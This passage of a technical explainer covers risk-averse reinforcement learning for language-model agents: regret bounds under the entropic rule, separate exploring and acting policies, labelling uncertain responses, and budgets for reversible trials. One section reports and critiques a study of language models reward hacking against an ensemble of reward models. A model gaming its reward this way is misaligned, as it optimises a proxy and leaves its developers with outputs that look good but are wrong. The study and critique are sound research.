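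Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) removed that factor in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. The factor came from a loose analysis and an exploration bonus that stayed too large in the later steps of the task. The table shows how the remaining factors grow, with each set to 1 for a risk-neutral agent.

| a × H | Growth of the lower bound on regret | Growth of the improved upper bound |
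|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 29 |
| 10 | 29 | 2,200 |

The number of attempts needed to reach a given average regret grows with the square of these factors. At aH = 10, even the lower bound implies about 870 times as many attempts.

The growth is exponential because a very risk-averse agent cares about events it almost never sees. Suppose a ten-step task normally earns 10 points but has a 1-in-22,000 chance of earning 0. That chance lowers the mean by only 0.0005 points but, at a = 1, lowers the certainty equivalent by 0.69 points. The agent may therefore need tens of thousands of attempts to find out whether the danger exists.

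Fei and colleagues' risk-averse agent still explores optimistically. It subtracts its exploration bonus from the estimated average of exp(−a r), which raises the certainty equivalent of actions it has rarely tried. An agent can therefore be averse to random outcomes and optimistic about what it doesn't yet know.

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, find a similar increase in the samples needed under the recursive entropic rule, which applies the same a at every step of a discounted task. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as exp(a/(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor, and the number their algorithm needs grows like exp(2a/(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, these factors are 2.7 and 7.4 at a = 0.01, but 22,000 and 485 million at a = 0.1. Their agent can query a simulator about any situation, so the increase occurs even when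 exploration is easy.

All these results assume that the reward functions are fixed and that what happens after each action is random. Caution about an unknown reward function need not hinder learning as much, because the posterior narrows as the agent receives labels, and the penalty shrinks with it. The results do matter for an agent that applies the entropic rule to both kinds of uncertainty together, which is one way to keep its plans consistent over a long task.

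### Hacking after conservative training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO at three values of the KL coefficient β, the highest being the most cautious. They then trained each version further on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured true reward by the share of correct answers.

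To measure hacking, they divide the reward models' score and the accuracy each by its value at the start of the second stage, then take the gap between the two. "Damage" is this gap summed over training, counting only the periods when it is positive.

| β in the first stage | Damage in the second stage | Average disagreement among the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
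| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied. The policy then has fewer ways to improve its true reward, and further training pushes it toward responses on which the reward models disagree.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes from only three settings and one family of models, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. The policies' entropy, which measures how varied their word choices are, was nearly the same at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative policy gained a little entropy in the second stage. The theory doesn't support the explanation either. Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy falls as β rises, but they derive the opposite in their appendix.

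The second stage also differed between the runs. It penalized moving away from the first-stage policy, and the formula for the penalty's strength contains β. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of conservative training in the first stage from that of a different penalty in the second.

The gap used to measure damage also has a problem. It was negative for most of the training and reached about −3 million in the run with the lowest β. The likely cause is that the starting accuracy was zero. The formula divides by that accuracy and replaces a zero with about one ten-millionth, so a later accuracy of 36% would count as about 3 million and far outweigh the reward models' score. If so, the gap would show little damage in that run however much hacking took place.

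Even a clean result would be weak evidence about the risk parameter a, because the coefficient β measures caution about leaving the reference policy, and the second stage had no penalty for disagreement among the reward models. It is still plausible that a policy whose responses vary little is a poor source of new data. A developer can check for this by measuring how varied the cautious policy's responses are before using them to collect labels.

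### Separate policies for exploring and acting

An agent can avoid the trap by using one policy to collect data and another to make the decisions that matter. *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic* (Nauman and Cygan, 2025) does this for simulated robots. Two networks estimate the value of each action, and the mean and standard deviation of their estimates give a lower and an upper bound. If the estimates are 4 and 10, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 3, so the bounds one standard deviation from the mean are 4 and 10. An optimistic policy, which maximizes the upper bound, chooses the robot's actions during training. A pessimistic policy, which maximizes the lower bound, learns from the results and is the one Nauman and Cygan evaluate.

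On 30 movement and manipulation tasks, the method matched the best competing algorithm's final performance in 60% of the training steps, though it used about 15% more computing time than a standard method. Using the optimistic policy for both jobs cut the score to between 8% and 17% of the full method's. The two policies have to stay fairly similar, or the pessimistic one learns from situations it would never reach. Without a KL penalty to keep them close, the score fell to between 42% and 77% of the full method's.

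These robots received the true reward for whatever they tried, and a fall in a simulator harms nobody. A chatbot developer can do the equivalent by having annotators label an exploring policy's responses while a cautious policy answers users. The developer should train the cautious policy only on a reward model that has learned from those new labels. Without the labels, the exploring policy's optimism only speeds up reward hacking.

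### Labels for uncertain responses

Annotators can judge a response that no user will ever receive, so labelling removes most of the risk from exploration. In the earlier example, the known option is worth 1.0 and the untried one has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1.0. If a label measures the untried option's value with a noise standard deviation of 1, one label cuts the posterior variance from 1 to 0.5. At a = 1, the penalty then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The agent switches if the new posterior mean is above 1.25, which happens 47% of the time. The average reward per round rises from 1.0 to 1.38 without any change to a.

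High uncertainty alone doesn't justify requesting a label. A response with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 is as uncertain as the untried option, but it is so unlikely to beat 1.0 that even learning its exact value would gain less than 0.001 points per round. The best candidates for labeling are pairs where the agent picks one response with the penalty and the other without it, which are the same pairs that test whether the penalty helps.

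The developer should choose which responses to label without using the agent's penalized objective, since an agent averse to reward uncertainty will sometimes give up reward to avoid information. The developer should also spend part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen responses, because selecting only those on which the reward models disagree will miss the errors they all share.

### Reversible trials and an exploration budget

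An agent can learn some things only by acting, such as whether a new way of organizing a long coding task works. The downside of a trial depends on whether the agent can go back. Suppose the agent has ten rounds left and a = 0.5, and one trial reveals the untried option's value. If it can return to the known option afterwards, trying has a certainty equivalent 0.68 points higher than never trying. If it must keep its first choice for all ten rounds, trying is 23 points worse, because any shortfall repeats ten times.

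A developer can therefore let an agent explore more when it writes drafts or works in test environments and copies of a codebase than when it sends emails or deletes files. A person should decide which actions count as reversible, since an agent that overrates an action may also misjudge how easily it can undo the effects. Advice to a user is a borderline case, because the chatbot can correct it later but the user may already have acted on it.

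Even reversible trials can lose reward, and Sentenac and colleagues offer a way to limit the loss. Their algorithm acts pessimistically by default and explores only when it has enough credit. The developer sets a tolerated loss per round, and each cautious round, including those still to come, adds that amount to the credit. To calculate how much credit a trial uses, the algorithm assumes the option's reward is at its lower confidence bound.

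Suppose the tolerated loss is 0.05 per round, which makes the benchmark 0.95, and the untried option's lower bound is two standard deviations below its mean, or −0.8. Trying the option then requires 1.75 points of credit, and the agent will try it if the task lasts at least 37 rounds. If the task's length is unknown, the algorithm starts with a guess of two rounds and doubles the guess each time the task outlasts it. Sentenac and colleagues prove that, whatever the task's length, this does nearly as well as the better of pure optimism and pure pessimism. Their proof assumes that the agent observes a reward after every round, so a chatbot developer would have to replace that feedback with labels or audits.

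### Lowering the risk parameter

As data accumulate, the penalty falls even if a stays fixed. With a = 1 and the same noisy labels as before, the penalty on the untried option is 0.5 with no labels, 0.1 with four and 0.05 with nine. A developer who also lowers a on a schedule reduces caution twice for the same evidence.

A better reason to lower a is that the uncertainty estimates have become more trustworthy. A large a partly protects against a posterior that is too narrow, a problem that more training data don't automatically fix. Reward models retrained on one policy's responses may come to agree with one another while all being wrong about other responses. The developer should therefore repeat the calibration checks with new human labels on responses from both the cautious policy and the exploring one, and lower a only if the intervals are still well calibrated for both.

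It is sensible to lower a in small steps, for example by no more than half in each round of retraining, because each reduction lets the policy reach responses the last check didn't cover. If the next check finds that the reward models are overconfident about those responses, the developer should raise a again and keep it there until new labels have corrected the models.
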